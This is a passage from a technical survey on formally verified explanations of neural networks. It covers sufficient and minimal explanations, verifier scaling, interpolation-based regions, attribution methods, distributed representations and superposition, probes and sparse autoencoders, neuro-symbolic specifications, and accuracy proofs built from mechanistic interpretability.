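When ε is small, every point in the range is unsafe, so the verifier doesn't have to hold any inputs fixed. An engineer can conclude from this that the violation isn't an isolated point, but not which input caused it. Wu and colleagues found the same effect with an image of a handwritten 0. When each pixel could change by 1%, none had to be held fixed. As the range grew to 5%, 10% and 100%, more pixels did. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the results for several ranges together as a coloured map.

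The middle row has two correct answers. If ε is 0.6, x₁ can't fall below 0.4, so with x₂ held at 0, y is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Holding x₂ is therefore sufficient, and so is holding x₁. The deletion algorithm returns x₂ = 0 if it tries to free x₁ first, and x₁ = 1 if it tries to free x₂ first. An engineer who saw only one of these answers could easily assume there was no other. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes such alternatives as different ways to justify the same prediction.

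Testing x₁ and x₂ separately and then freeing both would also be a mistake. The output stays unsafe if either varies alone, but together they can lower y to −0.3. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this by limiting the total effect of the freed features. They use a linear bound on the network to calculate how far each feature could move the output in the worst case. Here y starts at 1.5, and at ε = 0.6, x₁ can lower it by 1.2, x₂ by 0.6, and x₃ not at all. The verifier can free x₃ with either of the others, but not all three, because together they could lower y by 1.8. Choosing as many features as the limit allows is a version of the knapsack problem, and solving it frees many features at once without testing them in any order. The explanation may be larger than necessary because the bound is approximate, but it is always sufficient.

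### The smallest explanation

Minimal explanations of the same output can differ in size. Bassan and Katz give a toy network with three inputs, each 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first two inputs together form a minimal explanation, but fixing the third alone also forces the output.

Finding a minimum explanation is much harder than finding a minimal one. Checking whether one candidate is sufficient takes a verification query, and n features give 2ⁿ candidates. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, which researchers believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. Much of the difficulty comes from features acting in combination. In a neural additive model, a separate small network reads each feature and the results are added up, so a verifier can examine each feature's effect on its own. *Provably Explaining Neural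 Additive Models* (2026) shows that the number of queries then grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again if even small groups of features can interact.

For ordinary networks, Bassan and Katz settle for a bound on how much larger an explanation could be than the minimum. They look for single features, and pairs of features, that can change the output while all other features are held fixed. Any sufficient explanation must include each of these single features and at least one feature from each pair, which gives a lower limit on its size. If the limit is 5 and the deletion algorithm has found an explanation with 7 features, that explanation is at most 7/5 times the minimum size. After an hour on networks with 40 hidden units, this ratio averaged 1.61 for digits and 1.19 for images of clothing.

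### From VeriX to networks with 230,000 ReLU units

Wu and colleagues mention earlier work on very simple networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that distinguished two digits. They used the deletion algorithm with Marabou on larger image classifiers. For digits, with ε at 5%, an explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds to compute. An explanation for a traffic sign took 854 seconds, even though ε was only 0.5%.

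They tested the pixels in order of sensitivity, starting with those that affected the network's confidence least when changed. With a random order, the average explanation for digits grew to 294 pixels. They also tried a verifier that doesn't search exhaustively. It cut the time to 106 seconds, but the explanations grew to 331 pixels, because the algorithm has to keep any pixel the verifier can't decide about in the explanation.

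Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduced the computing time by shrinking the network. Like the proposal for shorter certificates, their method merges similar units. An explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, but it may hold more features fixed than necessary. In their toy example, holding the third of three inputs fixed is sufficient in the original network. In the merged network, the scores of the two classes range from 4 to 28 and from 17 to 59, so they overlap and the verifier can't confirm the explanation. Splitting one unit off again narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap, so the verifier can confirm it.

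Their method repeats this refinement only when it has to, and it eventually reaches the same minimal explanation as the deletion algorithm on the full network. These are the average times:

| Images | Original network | With merging and refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

The new method also gives smaller explanations when stopped early. After 100 seconds on each digit, its explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method.

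On larger networks, the main problem is that the verifier often runs out of time. The standard method then holds the feature, so the explanation mixes features that matter with features that nobody could decide about. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, separate the two. Their "verifier-optimal" explanations sort the features into three groups:

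- Invariants, which the verifier has proved can all vary together.
- Counterfactuals, for which it found an input that changes the output.
- Unknowns, for which it reached no answer.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. In later queries, the verifier leaves the unknown features free along with the invariants, which makes changes to the output easier to find. In an example with nine features, the standard method ran out of time on features 7 and 9 and found a change only for feature 6. When feature 7 stayed free, the verifier found changes for features 6, 8 and 9, and only feature 7 remained unknown.

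De Palma and colleagues tried both definitions on networks with 24,600 and 230,000 ReLU units, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. Their averages cover ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger:

| ReLU units | Images | Method | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | Digits | Standard | 0 | 248 | 45 min |
| | | Verifier-optimal | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
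| | Objects | Standard | 0 | 461 | 150 min |
| | | Verifier-optimal | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | Digits | Standard | 0 | 452 | 239 min |
| | | Verifier-optimal | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| | Objects | Standard | 0 | 731 | 425 min |
| | | Verifier-optimal | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

The standard method took an average of 45 minutes to 7 hours per image, depending on the network and the images. It never found a counterfactual, so it gave no evidence that any particular pixel mattered. The new definition is better, and it records what a timeout left undecided.

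The label "counterfactual" means only that the output can change when the feature varies together with the invariants and the unknowns, and the unknowns may account for much of that change. In the nine-feature example, feature 8 was an invariant under the standard method and a counterfactual under the new one. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things.

Scale remains a problem. The explanations for digits on the largest network include 457 of 784 pixels and each take over an hour to compute, even though that network was trained to be easy to verify.

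### Explaining a series of actions

For a controller, the output to be explained may be a whole series of actions. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extended the definition to this case. An explanation fixes the values of some features at each step, and it is sufficient if those values force the network to choose the same actions throughout. Fixing a feature at one step can make it unnecessary to fix any at the next. If a target doesn't move, for example, fixing its position once determines it for the whole run.

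Bassan and colleagues work through the steps in order, with all the features of later steps held fixed. If freeing a feature changes any action, it must change the action at the current step first, so each query needs only one copy of the network. The more obvious method joins one copy per step into a single large network, which makes verification very slow.

They tested several methods on a program that moves through a grid towards a target, with eight inputs per step and up to 14 steps. The averages cover only the cases each method solved:

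| Method | Guarantee | Time | Features held | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in one query | Minimal | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Each step by itself | Sufficient only | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Steps in order | Minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Backwards search for features that can change an action | Minimum | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

In one run of eight steps, 5 of the 64 inputs forced the entire path. They were some of the position readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step. An engineer could read an explanation this short in a few seconds.

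For a collision, however, this definition is slightly too strict. The held features must force exactly the same advisories, but a different series of advisories might also end in a collision. An engineer would prefer to know which readings made a collision unavoidable. To find them, the verifier would have to trace the aircraft's path under every alternative series of advisories. The shortcut wouldn't apply, because a change in one action would no longer show whether the collision could be avoided.

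### Explanations that cover a region

An explanation that fixes a feature at one exact value also gives little information about nearby inputs. In the worked example, the explanation is x₁ = 1, but the certificate proves that every input with x₁ above 0.75 is unsafe, because the certificate's total stays negative for all of them.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, extract such regions from the proof automatically, using Craig interpolation. Suppose two sets of constraints, A and B, contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only the variables they share. Let A hold the input at its actual values, and let B describe the network together with an output that lacks the property. The shared variables are the inputs, so the interpolant describes a region around the original input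 where the property always holds. For the violation at (1, 0, 1), one interpolant is

2x₁ − x₂ > 0.5x₃.

This is exactly the set of unsafe inputs. It also shows how the three inputs trade off against one another, which no list of features held fixed can do.

Labbaf and colleagues tried the method on a network with 50 hidden units that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 measurements. An ordinary minimal explanation took 13 queries and freed 38% of the features on average. Interpolation took one query and half the time, and it loosened the limits on every feature. But the resulting formulas had 51 inequalities on average, which is a lot to read. Removing the superfluous ones took 8 to 17 seconds per patient and left between 4 and 6. On two larger networks, the removal ran out of time. For a controller with a handful of inputs, such a short formula may be the most useful explanation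 a verifier can produce.

### Attribution methods

Most tools for explaining neural networks score each feature for its influence on the output, without using a verifier. This is called attribution. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. At the violation (1, 0, 1), the gradients are 2 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and −0.5 for x₃. x₁ therefore ranks first, which agrees with the verifier's result.

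At the safe input (0, 1, 1), the gradients are misleading because they describe only the effect of very small changes. The first ReLU unit is inactive there, so the gradients for x₁ and x₂ are zero and only x₃ seems to matter. But x₁ = 0 is by itself a sufficient explanation of why the output is safe, and raising x₁ to 1 would make the output unsafe.

Other methods use the network's behaviour further from the input. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour nearby, and SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features. Neither comes with a guarantee. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) points out that a SHAP explanation can include completely irrelevant features, which its own formal explanations provably exclude. Anchors and SIS look for sets of features that are almost sufficient, which Anchors does using random samples. In the tests in *Explaining,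 Fast and Slow*, Anchors' sets were sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of objects, compared with 22%, 6% and 0% for SIS. This is a strict standard because both methods aim only for near-sufficiency, but an engineer who needs a guarantee can't rely on them.

Attribution's main advantages are speed and scale. Wu and colleagues measured 9 seconds per digit for LIME and 13 for Anchors, compared with 175 for VeriX. SIS is an exception, taking longer on digits than the verified method of *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, so it can be done for networks far larger than any verifier can handle. Attribution also ranks features by importance, whereas a sufficient explanation treats all the held features alike.

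Verified methods also depend on attribution. VeriX orders pixels by a sensitivity score, and Bassan and Katz use LIME for the same purpose. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. The circularity does little harm, since a bad order can make an explanation larger but never insufficient.

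An engineer could combine the two more directly by taking the highest-ranked features from an attribution method and using the verifier to check whether they are sufficient. That takes one query instead of hundreds. An UNSAT result would prove that the features are an explanation, though not necessarily a minimal one. If the result is SAT, the verifier would supply an input that has the same values for those features but a different output.

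### What a held pixel means

A proof of sufficiency doesn't make an explanation easy to understand. VeriX's explanations for digits include many black background pixels, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the network uses the absence of white there to rule out other digits. For a network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, the explanations include the centreline but also an area at the bottom of the image where there is no line. Any account of why these blank areas matter is still a person's guess, because the verifier establishes only that the pixels in the explanation were enough to determine the output.

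Bassan and Katz try to make explanations more readable by dividing the image into patches of related pixels and fixing or freeing each patch as a whole. The proof still applies, and every test finished within an hour because there were fewer queries to run. The explanations contain more pixels, but they judged them easier to understand. However, the explanations depend on how the image is divided, and a patch may not correspond to anything the network uses.

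Controllers with a few named inputs largely avoid this problem. An engineer can make sense of "the distance was 1,600 feet and the closing speed was high", but not of "pixels 212, 213 and 240 were black". Explaining these controllers also takes few queries, so they seem better suited to the method than the image networks that dominate the experiments.

For either kind of network, the explanation covers only the inputs. In the worked example, it shows that x₁ = 1 forced the violation, but not that x₁ acted through the first ReLU unit. Bassan, Amir and colleagues suggest extending their work to features in the hidden layers. The verifier could then hold hidden units fixed instead of inputs, but the engineer would need to know what each unit represented.

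## Distributed representations and what a proof can express

A verifier can prove that part of an input forced an unsafe output, but the proof refers to hidden units that nobody has interpreted. Each branch of a proof tree assumes something like "unit 4 is inactive", whereas an engineer wants a reason such as "the network represented the intruder as being on the left". Translating these assumptions into such reasons is easy if each unit represents a single fact. But trained networks usually use distributed representations, which encode each piece of information across many units, each of which also helps encode many others.

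### When a unit's phase stands for a fact

Suppose a controller has two inputs. One is s, the intruder's distance to the left in thousands of feet (negative if it is on the right), and the other is v, its speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Unit 4 receives

0.3 − 2s − 0.1v.

If the intruder is at least 150 feet to the left, 2s is at least 0.3, so the unit is inactive at any speed. Conversely, if the unit is inactive, 2s is at least 0.2, so the intruder is at least 100 feet to the left. A verifier could prove both statements. For a unit in a deeper layer, it would run the same kind of query on the part of the network that leads up to that unit.

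The two statements have different uses. Suppose a leaf of the proof tree shows that no violation exists while unit 4 is inactive. The first statement then implies that no violation exists while the intruder is at least 150 feet to the left, which an engineer can understand without knowing anything about unit 4. The second statement lets the engineer conclude that the intruder was on the left in any counterexample where unit 4 is inactive.

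If 0.1v becomes v, the unit is inactive both for a stationary intruder 200 feet to the left and for one at top speed 300 feet to the right. Its phase still has an exact meaning (2s + v is at least 0.3), but no one would have a name for that condition. A unit several layers deeper combines many such conditions, and a statement of its exact meaning may be too long to help.

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) gives an example of a whole network that translates exactly into a logical formula. The network has two units, A and B, with values of 0 or 1, and from any starting point it ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If 1 means true and 0 means false, these states represent "A and B are both true or both false". But if those meanings were swapped for A only, the same states would represent "exactly one of A and B is true". *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*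 (2025) therefore defines what a network encodes relative to a stated rule for interpreting its states and another for combining the results. A translated proof would have to include such rules, because the weights alone don't determine them.

### Labels and structure

An engineer could write "left" next to unit 4 in a certificate, but the label would have no effect on the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), used this point against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule works for any expression of that form, however long. In the second machine, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The "A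 and B" node has no part that means A, and swapping the labels would not change how the machine runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a machine Classical if its representations have meaningful parts and its operations depend on how those parts fit together. A proof certificate is Classical in this sense, because it consists of smaller statements and the checker applies the same rules to all of them. The network it describes is not Classical, so the certificate's structure stops at the level of single units, below which there are only numbers.

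Spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it meaningful parts either. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider the proposal that a thought is a set of active features. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would then both be represented by the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}. A controller that tracked two intruders could have the same problem. If "left", "right", "fast" and "slow" are all active, the active features don't determine which intruder is fast.

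Adding a feature for every combination would fix this, but Fodor and Pylyshyn object that a mind would then need about as many features as a language has sentences. The objection is much weaker for a controller, since two sides and two speeds need only four combined features, and an ACAS Xu network has five inputs. The objection becomes serious for networks that process whole scenes or language.

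### Smolensky's reply

Smolensky (1988), a leading defender of connectionism, replied that this argument applies only to networks that use one unit per concept. He argued that a pattern of activity in a distributed network does have parts. Subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee" leaves features such as brown liquid, burnt odour and liquid touching porcelain, which together represent coffee.

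However, this remainder represents coffee in a cup. Starting from "can with coffee" or "tree with coffee" would leave a different remainder. The patterns for coffee are similar enough to have similar effects, but no single pattern is common to them all. Smolensky regards this dependence on context as a normal property of such networks. A translation used in a proof may therefore hold in one part of the input range and fail in another. The pattern for "on the left" might differ between a distant intruder and a close one, so a certificate would have to state the range in which each translation applies.

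Networks can also represent which property belongs to which object. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes a general method for this, the tensor product. Each property and each position gets a vector, for example (1, 0) for both "fast" and "left", and (0, 1) for both "slow" and "right". The method combines a property with a position by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, then adds the resulting vectors for all the pairs. "Fast on the left and slow on the right" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), while "slow on the left and fast on the right" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0).

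Rotating the vectors spreads each pair over several units without losing information. As long as the vectors for the two positions stay at right angles, a simple calculation recovers which property goes with which position. So distributed storage doesn't by itself prevent an exact translation. But here a designer chose the vectors and can look them up, while a trained network doesn't come with a list of them.

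Smolensky was less hopeful about failures. He wrote that when a network fails to reach its goal because its internal state misrepresents the world, it isn't possible in general to trace the failure to one part of that state. He called this the assignment of blame problem and credited learning procedures with solving it. Those procedures adjust the weights until the network performs better, but like CARE's repairs, this removes the fault without explaining it.

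He also described each connection as a "soft constraint", which makes something more likely but which other connections can override. Only the whole set of connections has a definite consequence, and adding another connection can reverse it. The equations in a proof are hard constraints, so if a few contradict one another, adding more can't remove the contradiction. A few equations can therefore be enough to prove a leaf even when no small group of connections, taken as evidence about the world, explains the output.

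### Whether one belief can cause an output

Common sense treats beliefs as separate states that can each have their own effects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, call this assumption propositional modularity. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

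To show how a network could lack such facts, Ramsey and colleagues trained one to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). This network, Network A, had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. It learned all 16 statements and also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. Each answer depends on many weights and hidden units, and each weight helps to store many statements. They conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one particular statement helped to cause an answer.

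They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference encoded the new statement. The two networks also shared no identifiable feature of their weights and units that encoded the knowledge that dogs have fur.

Their main thesis is that if human memory works like this, beliefs as common sense understands them don't exist. The step about causes is the important one for verification. If it applies to a collision-avoidance network, the explanation "because it took the intruder to be on the left" would describe no fact that could be recorded, and better tools could not uncover one.

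Ramsey and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument. One is that the network may have a code, not yet noticed, that represents each statement separately. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knows the system can delete that sentence without changing the others. They concede that they can't rule this out and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they say critics must show that one is likely.

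Another reply is that a belief is a point in activation space, which has one dimension per hidden unit. For "Dogs have fur", Network A's four hidden units have the values (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues object that a person holds many beliefs at once, for years, while a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. If a belief is instead the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern, it lasts. But the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one can't be active while another is idle.

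The objection to points is weaker if a belief corresponds to a region of activation space, or to a direction with a threshold along it, because a single point can lie in many regions at once. How long a belief lasts matters less for a safety check, which concerns what the network represented during one decision. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations, from those that are only available, which it would encode in its weights. An engineer can get all the activations by running a counterexample through the network.

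Regions also give a meaning to the question about causes. An engineer could move the activations out of the region for "on the left", run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes. This works only if some regions match facts about the world. A network with four hidden units can't show whether larger trained networks have such regions.

### Three features in two dimensions

The tensor product needs a dimension for every combination. Trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions, at the price of some interference between them, which is known as superposition. The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

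- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their vectors add up. To read out feature 1, multiply the result by (1, 0), entry by entry, and add the products:

| Features present | Readout for feature 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2, or 3 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 |

With feature 1 alone, the readout is 1. Adding feature 2 lowers it to 0.5, so a fixed threshold of 0.75 misses feature 1 even though it is still present at full strength. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 fixes this case, but no threshold works for the last row. There the three vectors cancel out, leaving the network in the same state as when no feature is present, so no method of reading that state could distinguish the two cases.

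Single units are harder to interpret than the readouts. Suppose the two coordinates are the inputs to two ReLU units, and the features can have different strengths. The first unit is active when feature 1 is stronger than the average of the other two. The second is active when feature 2 is stronger than feature 3. "Unit 2 is active" therefore translates exactly into a comparison between two features, but it doesn't show how strong feature 2 is. Each unit depends on several features, so an engineer who saw unit 2 respond to feature 2 and labelled it "feature 2" would sometimes be wrong.

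Superposition works well when features rarely occur together. If all three are present in only one case in a million, a readout with a threshold of 0.25 will look perfect in ordinary tests. A proof has to cover that case too, so a verifier checking whether the readout always detects feature 1 should return it as a counterexample.

The proof format is easy to adapt. Current checkers accept only splits on the phase of a ReLU, but splitting a readout into at most 0.25 and at least 0.25 also covers every case. Each half gains one linear constraint, which a Farkas vector can use like any other. The verifier could split on the readout first and then on ReLU units. The certificate would then prove, for example, that no violation exists when the readout for feature 1 is at least 0.25, but it would not prove that the readout's label is accurate.

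### Probes and sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the feature vectors in advance, but a linear probe estimates one from labelled examples. To build a probe for "intruder on the left", a researcher runs the network on many encounters, records the activations of one layer, and fits a direction and a threshold that separate the encounters with an intruder on the left from the rest.

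For a controller with named inputs, a verifier can check the probe over the whole input range, as with unit 4 above. For a network that takes camera images as input, the evidence is usually the probe's accuracy on a test set, which doesn't cover every input. A probe can also detect information that the network doesn't use. If the later layers in the plane example used only the second coordinate, a probe along the first would still often detect feature 1, even though the first coordinate wouldn't affect the output. A researcher can test for this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes.

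Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input, in this case the activations h of one layer. It approximates them as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where each dᵢ is a direction and each aᵢ is the strength of a feature, which is never negative. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so that only a few features are active on any one input. There are usually many more features than dimensions, and people or other models then label each one by looking at inputs on which it is strong.

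The penalty can favour the wrong features. In the plane example, features 1 and 2 together give the vector (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. An autoencoder that has learned the true features needs two strengths of 1 to reproduce this vector, for a total of 2. A single new direction along (0.5, 0.87) reproduces it with a strength of 1. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by adding this combined feature. The learned feature labelled "feature 1" may then be inactive on inputs where feature 1 is present. Retraining from a different random start can also produce a partly different set of features.

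Many sparse autoencoders use ReLU, so a verifier could in principle attach one to the network and split on its units. "Feature 12 is inactive" would then be an ordinary phase in the proof tree, but the query would have many more units. The proof would also have to allow for the reconstruction error, because a proof about the reconstructed activations applies to a slightly different network. It could do this with an interval for the error, as in the earlier proposal for merging units, but a wide interval could make the property impossible to prove.

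Even with good reconstruction, an account of the mechanism can be wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points to two research teams that explained how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms. The paper also cites studies from 2021 to 2024 in which plausible explanations turned out to be misleading. Two incompatible accounts of a mechanism can't both be true, whereas two verifiers can produce proof certificates with completely different trees for the same property, and both can be valid.

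They propose judging explanations by several criteria. One is fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had seen when the explanation was written. Another is being hard to vary, which means that no small edit to the explanation adds more accuracy than complexity. These criteria would be useful for labels on features. If someone can keep adding exceptions to "intruder on the left" whenever the feature responds to something else, the label explains little. But the criteria only help to choose between explanations, and meeting them does not prove an explanation correct.

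Even a correct list of active features can leave out what an engineer needs to know. Chalmers describes a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which could represent either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system represents something as a fact or as a goal. A simple thermostat could represent both that the temperature is 60 degrees and that it should be 70. Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a system would record an AI's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar states over time. Such a log would come much closer than a list of phases to giving the reason an engineer wants. Telling facts from goals should be less of a problem for a collision-avoidance network, because its inputs describe the situation and its outputs score the possible actions.

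### Specifications for things that have no formula

Distributed representations also affect the safety property itself. "The car must brake for a pedestrian" is a clear rule, but a verifier needs it as constraints on pixels, and nobody can write a formula that covers every pedestrian in every position, posture and light. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They observe that if such a formula existed, engineers could program a detector directly, without machine learning.

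Their solution is to use a second network, g, as part of the rule. They train g to recognise stop signs and then ask the verifier to prove, for the driving network f and every image x:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This is an ordinary query about two networks that share an input. Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to handle it, without substantial changes to its core. They tested three kinds of property on classifiers for digits and German traffic signs, in 2,200 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. The networks were tiny, with between 10 and 105 hidden units each:

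| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g recognises a class, f outputs that class | Violated, with one timeout | Holds for every network |
| If an image resembles the training data and f assigns it to a given class, f is confident | Violated | Violated |
| f and g give nearly the same outputs | Violated | Violated |

The violations are unsurprising, because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy these properties. The traffic sign result in the first row is harder to believe. It means that no possible image, including random noise, made f and g disagree in this way in any of the 50 tasks. Xie and colleagues suggest that the low resolution of the images is responsible. But some of the g networks may never output "yes", which would make the property trivially true for them. One extra query per network would settle whether g can ever output "yes".

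The safety check now depends on the accuracy of the second network, g. If g wrongly detects a pedestrian in an empty street, the verifier may return a harmless image as a counterexample, and a person can spot the mistake. If g misses a pedestrian, the rule doesn't apply to that image, so the driving network f can fail to respond to the pedestrian and the verifier can still correctly return UNSAT. A proof certificate would confirm that result, because it covers only the relation between f and g.

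The danger is greatest when both networks miss the same things, such as pedestrians partly hidden behind parked cars. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data and preferably giving it a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks. That would let many manufacturers share the cost of testing g, but a fault in it would affect all of them.

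### Counterexamples that look like noise

A second network can also help restrict verification to realistic inputs. For the property about confidence, g was an autoencoder trained to reproduce digits. The property had to hold only for images that g could reproduce to within a small error, on the assumption that g would poorly reproduce anything unlike its training data.

Xie and colleagues then verified the digit networks again without this condition. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none that they examined looked close to a real digit. They judged the counterexamples found with the condition to be "substantially more meaningful and intuitive". However, they show only a few selected images and do not report how often each kind occurred, so the comparison illustrates the benefit but not its size.

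A noise image is still a valid counterexample to a rule about all images, but, as with rounding errors, it matters mainly if an attacker can choose the input. The autoencoder, which had only 10 hidden units, is also an imperfect filter. It accepts any image it can reproduce closely enough, even if the image is unrealistic. It may also reject a genuine but unusual digit, which the proof would then not cover.

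### Guarantees that ignore the inside

For many purposes, an engineer doesn't need to interpret the network. A proof of property 3 of ACAS Xu is valid whatever the hidden units represent, so the guarantee holds even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon are right about distributed networks.

This approach can work even when the network reads images. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, study a lane-keeping car that uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. They note that it is hard to define a lane in pixels but easy to state the safety requirement that the car stay inside its lane. So they leave LaneNet unexplained and calculate which readings from the perception system would keep the car safe.

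In a simplified version, let x be the car's true distance from the centre of the lane in metres, and suppose it must stay between −1 and 1. The perception system reports a distance z, and the controller moves the car to x − 0.5z. The next position is inside the lane exactly when z is between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. At x = 0.8, for example, any reading from −0.4 to 3.6 is safe. A reading of −0.6 would move the car to 1.1, outside the lane.

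Hsieh and colleagues fit a simple function to the perception system's average readings, then find the largest range around it that keeps the car safe. A program analysis tool confirms that the car stays in its lane whenever the readings stay within that range. Designers and auditors can understand the result, as the researchers intended, because it describes readings and positions without mentioning hidden units.

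The weak point is the link to the real network. Hsieh and colleagues use simulated images to measure how often the readings stay within the safe range. Under some conditions the rate was over 90%, but in parts of the state space it was poor. They don't try to prove that the readings always stay within the range, because they can't specify how every road, shadow and camera image affects them. The safety guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the readings that is supported by statistical evidence, not proof.

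When the condition fails, the record can still show that the car was 0.8 metres from the centre, that the reading was −0.6, and that anything below −0.4 was unsafe. An engineer would know from this that the perception system was at fault and by how much, and could add a second sensor or restrict the car to better lighting. The engineer would have to study the network itself to find out what in the image led LaneNet to that reading.

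## Experiments with proofs built from an account of the network's mechanism

An engineer who wants to know how a network like LaneNet arrived at a reading can use mechanistic interpretability, the study of what calculation a trained network performs. Its results are usually descriptions in ordinary language, backed by experiments on selected inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, which turns the description into a program that reads the network's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy. If the description is good, the bound should be close to the true accuracy and the computation should be short.

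### Turning a description into a bound

Each proof consists of a theorem and the record of running a program on a particular network. The theorem shows that, for every network of a given design, the program's output is at most the network's true accuracy. The theorem is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

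Some proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. A program that always outputs a bound of 0 is never wrong and takes almost no compute. A program that runs the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of compute. Running only a tenth of the inputs guarantees about a tenth of the accuracy. A description of the mechanism is useful if it improves on this trade-off between compute and the strength of the guarantee, by showing that the network must be right on many inputs without running each one.

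The program assumes the worst case for anything the description leaves out. If researchers believe that some part of the network hardly matters, the program calculates the most harm that part could do and allows for it. The bound therefore holds even if the description is false, though it may be useless.

An accuracy bound is weaker than a proof of a safety property. A guarantee of 95% accuracy allows failures on up to 5% of inputs and doesn't identify them. Because the program processes inputs in groups, it could save a list of the groups it failed to certify. The method also works for other scores that can be defined exactly.

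### Networks that find the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues deliberately chose a simple task, in which the network has to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 networks from different random starts, using less than 2.5% of the possible lists. The average accuracy over all lists was 99.92%.

Each network is a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with one layer and no ReLU units. It stores each number as a vector with 32 entries. A component called an attention head compares the last number in the list with all four numbers, including itself, and gives each a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, where a number's weight grows exponentially with its score. It uses these weights to average information from the four vectors, and the network computes its answer mainly from that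 average.

Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. The attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 39. In the list (12, 40, 7, 38), 40 gets about 92% of the weight and 38 gets almost all the rest, so the output is 40.

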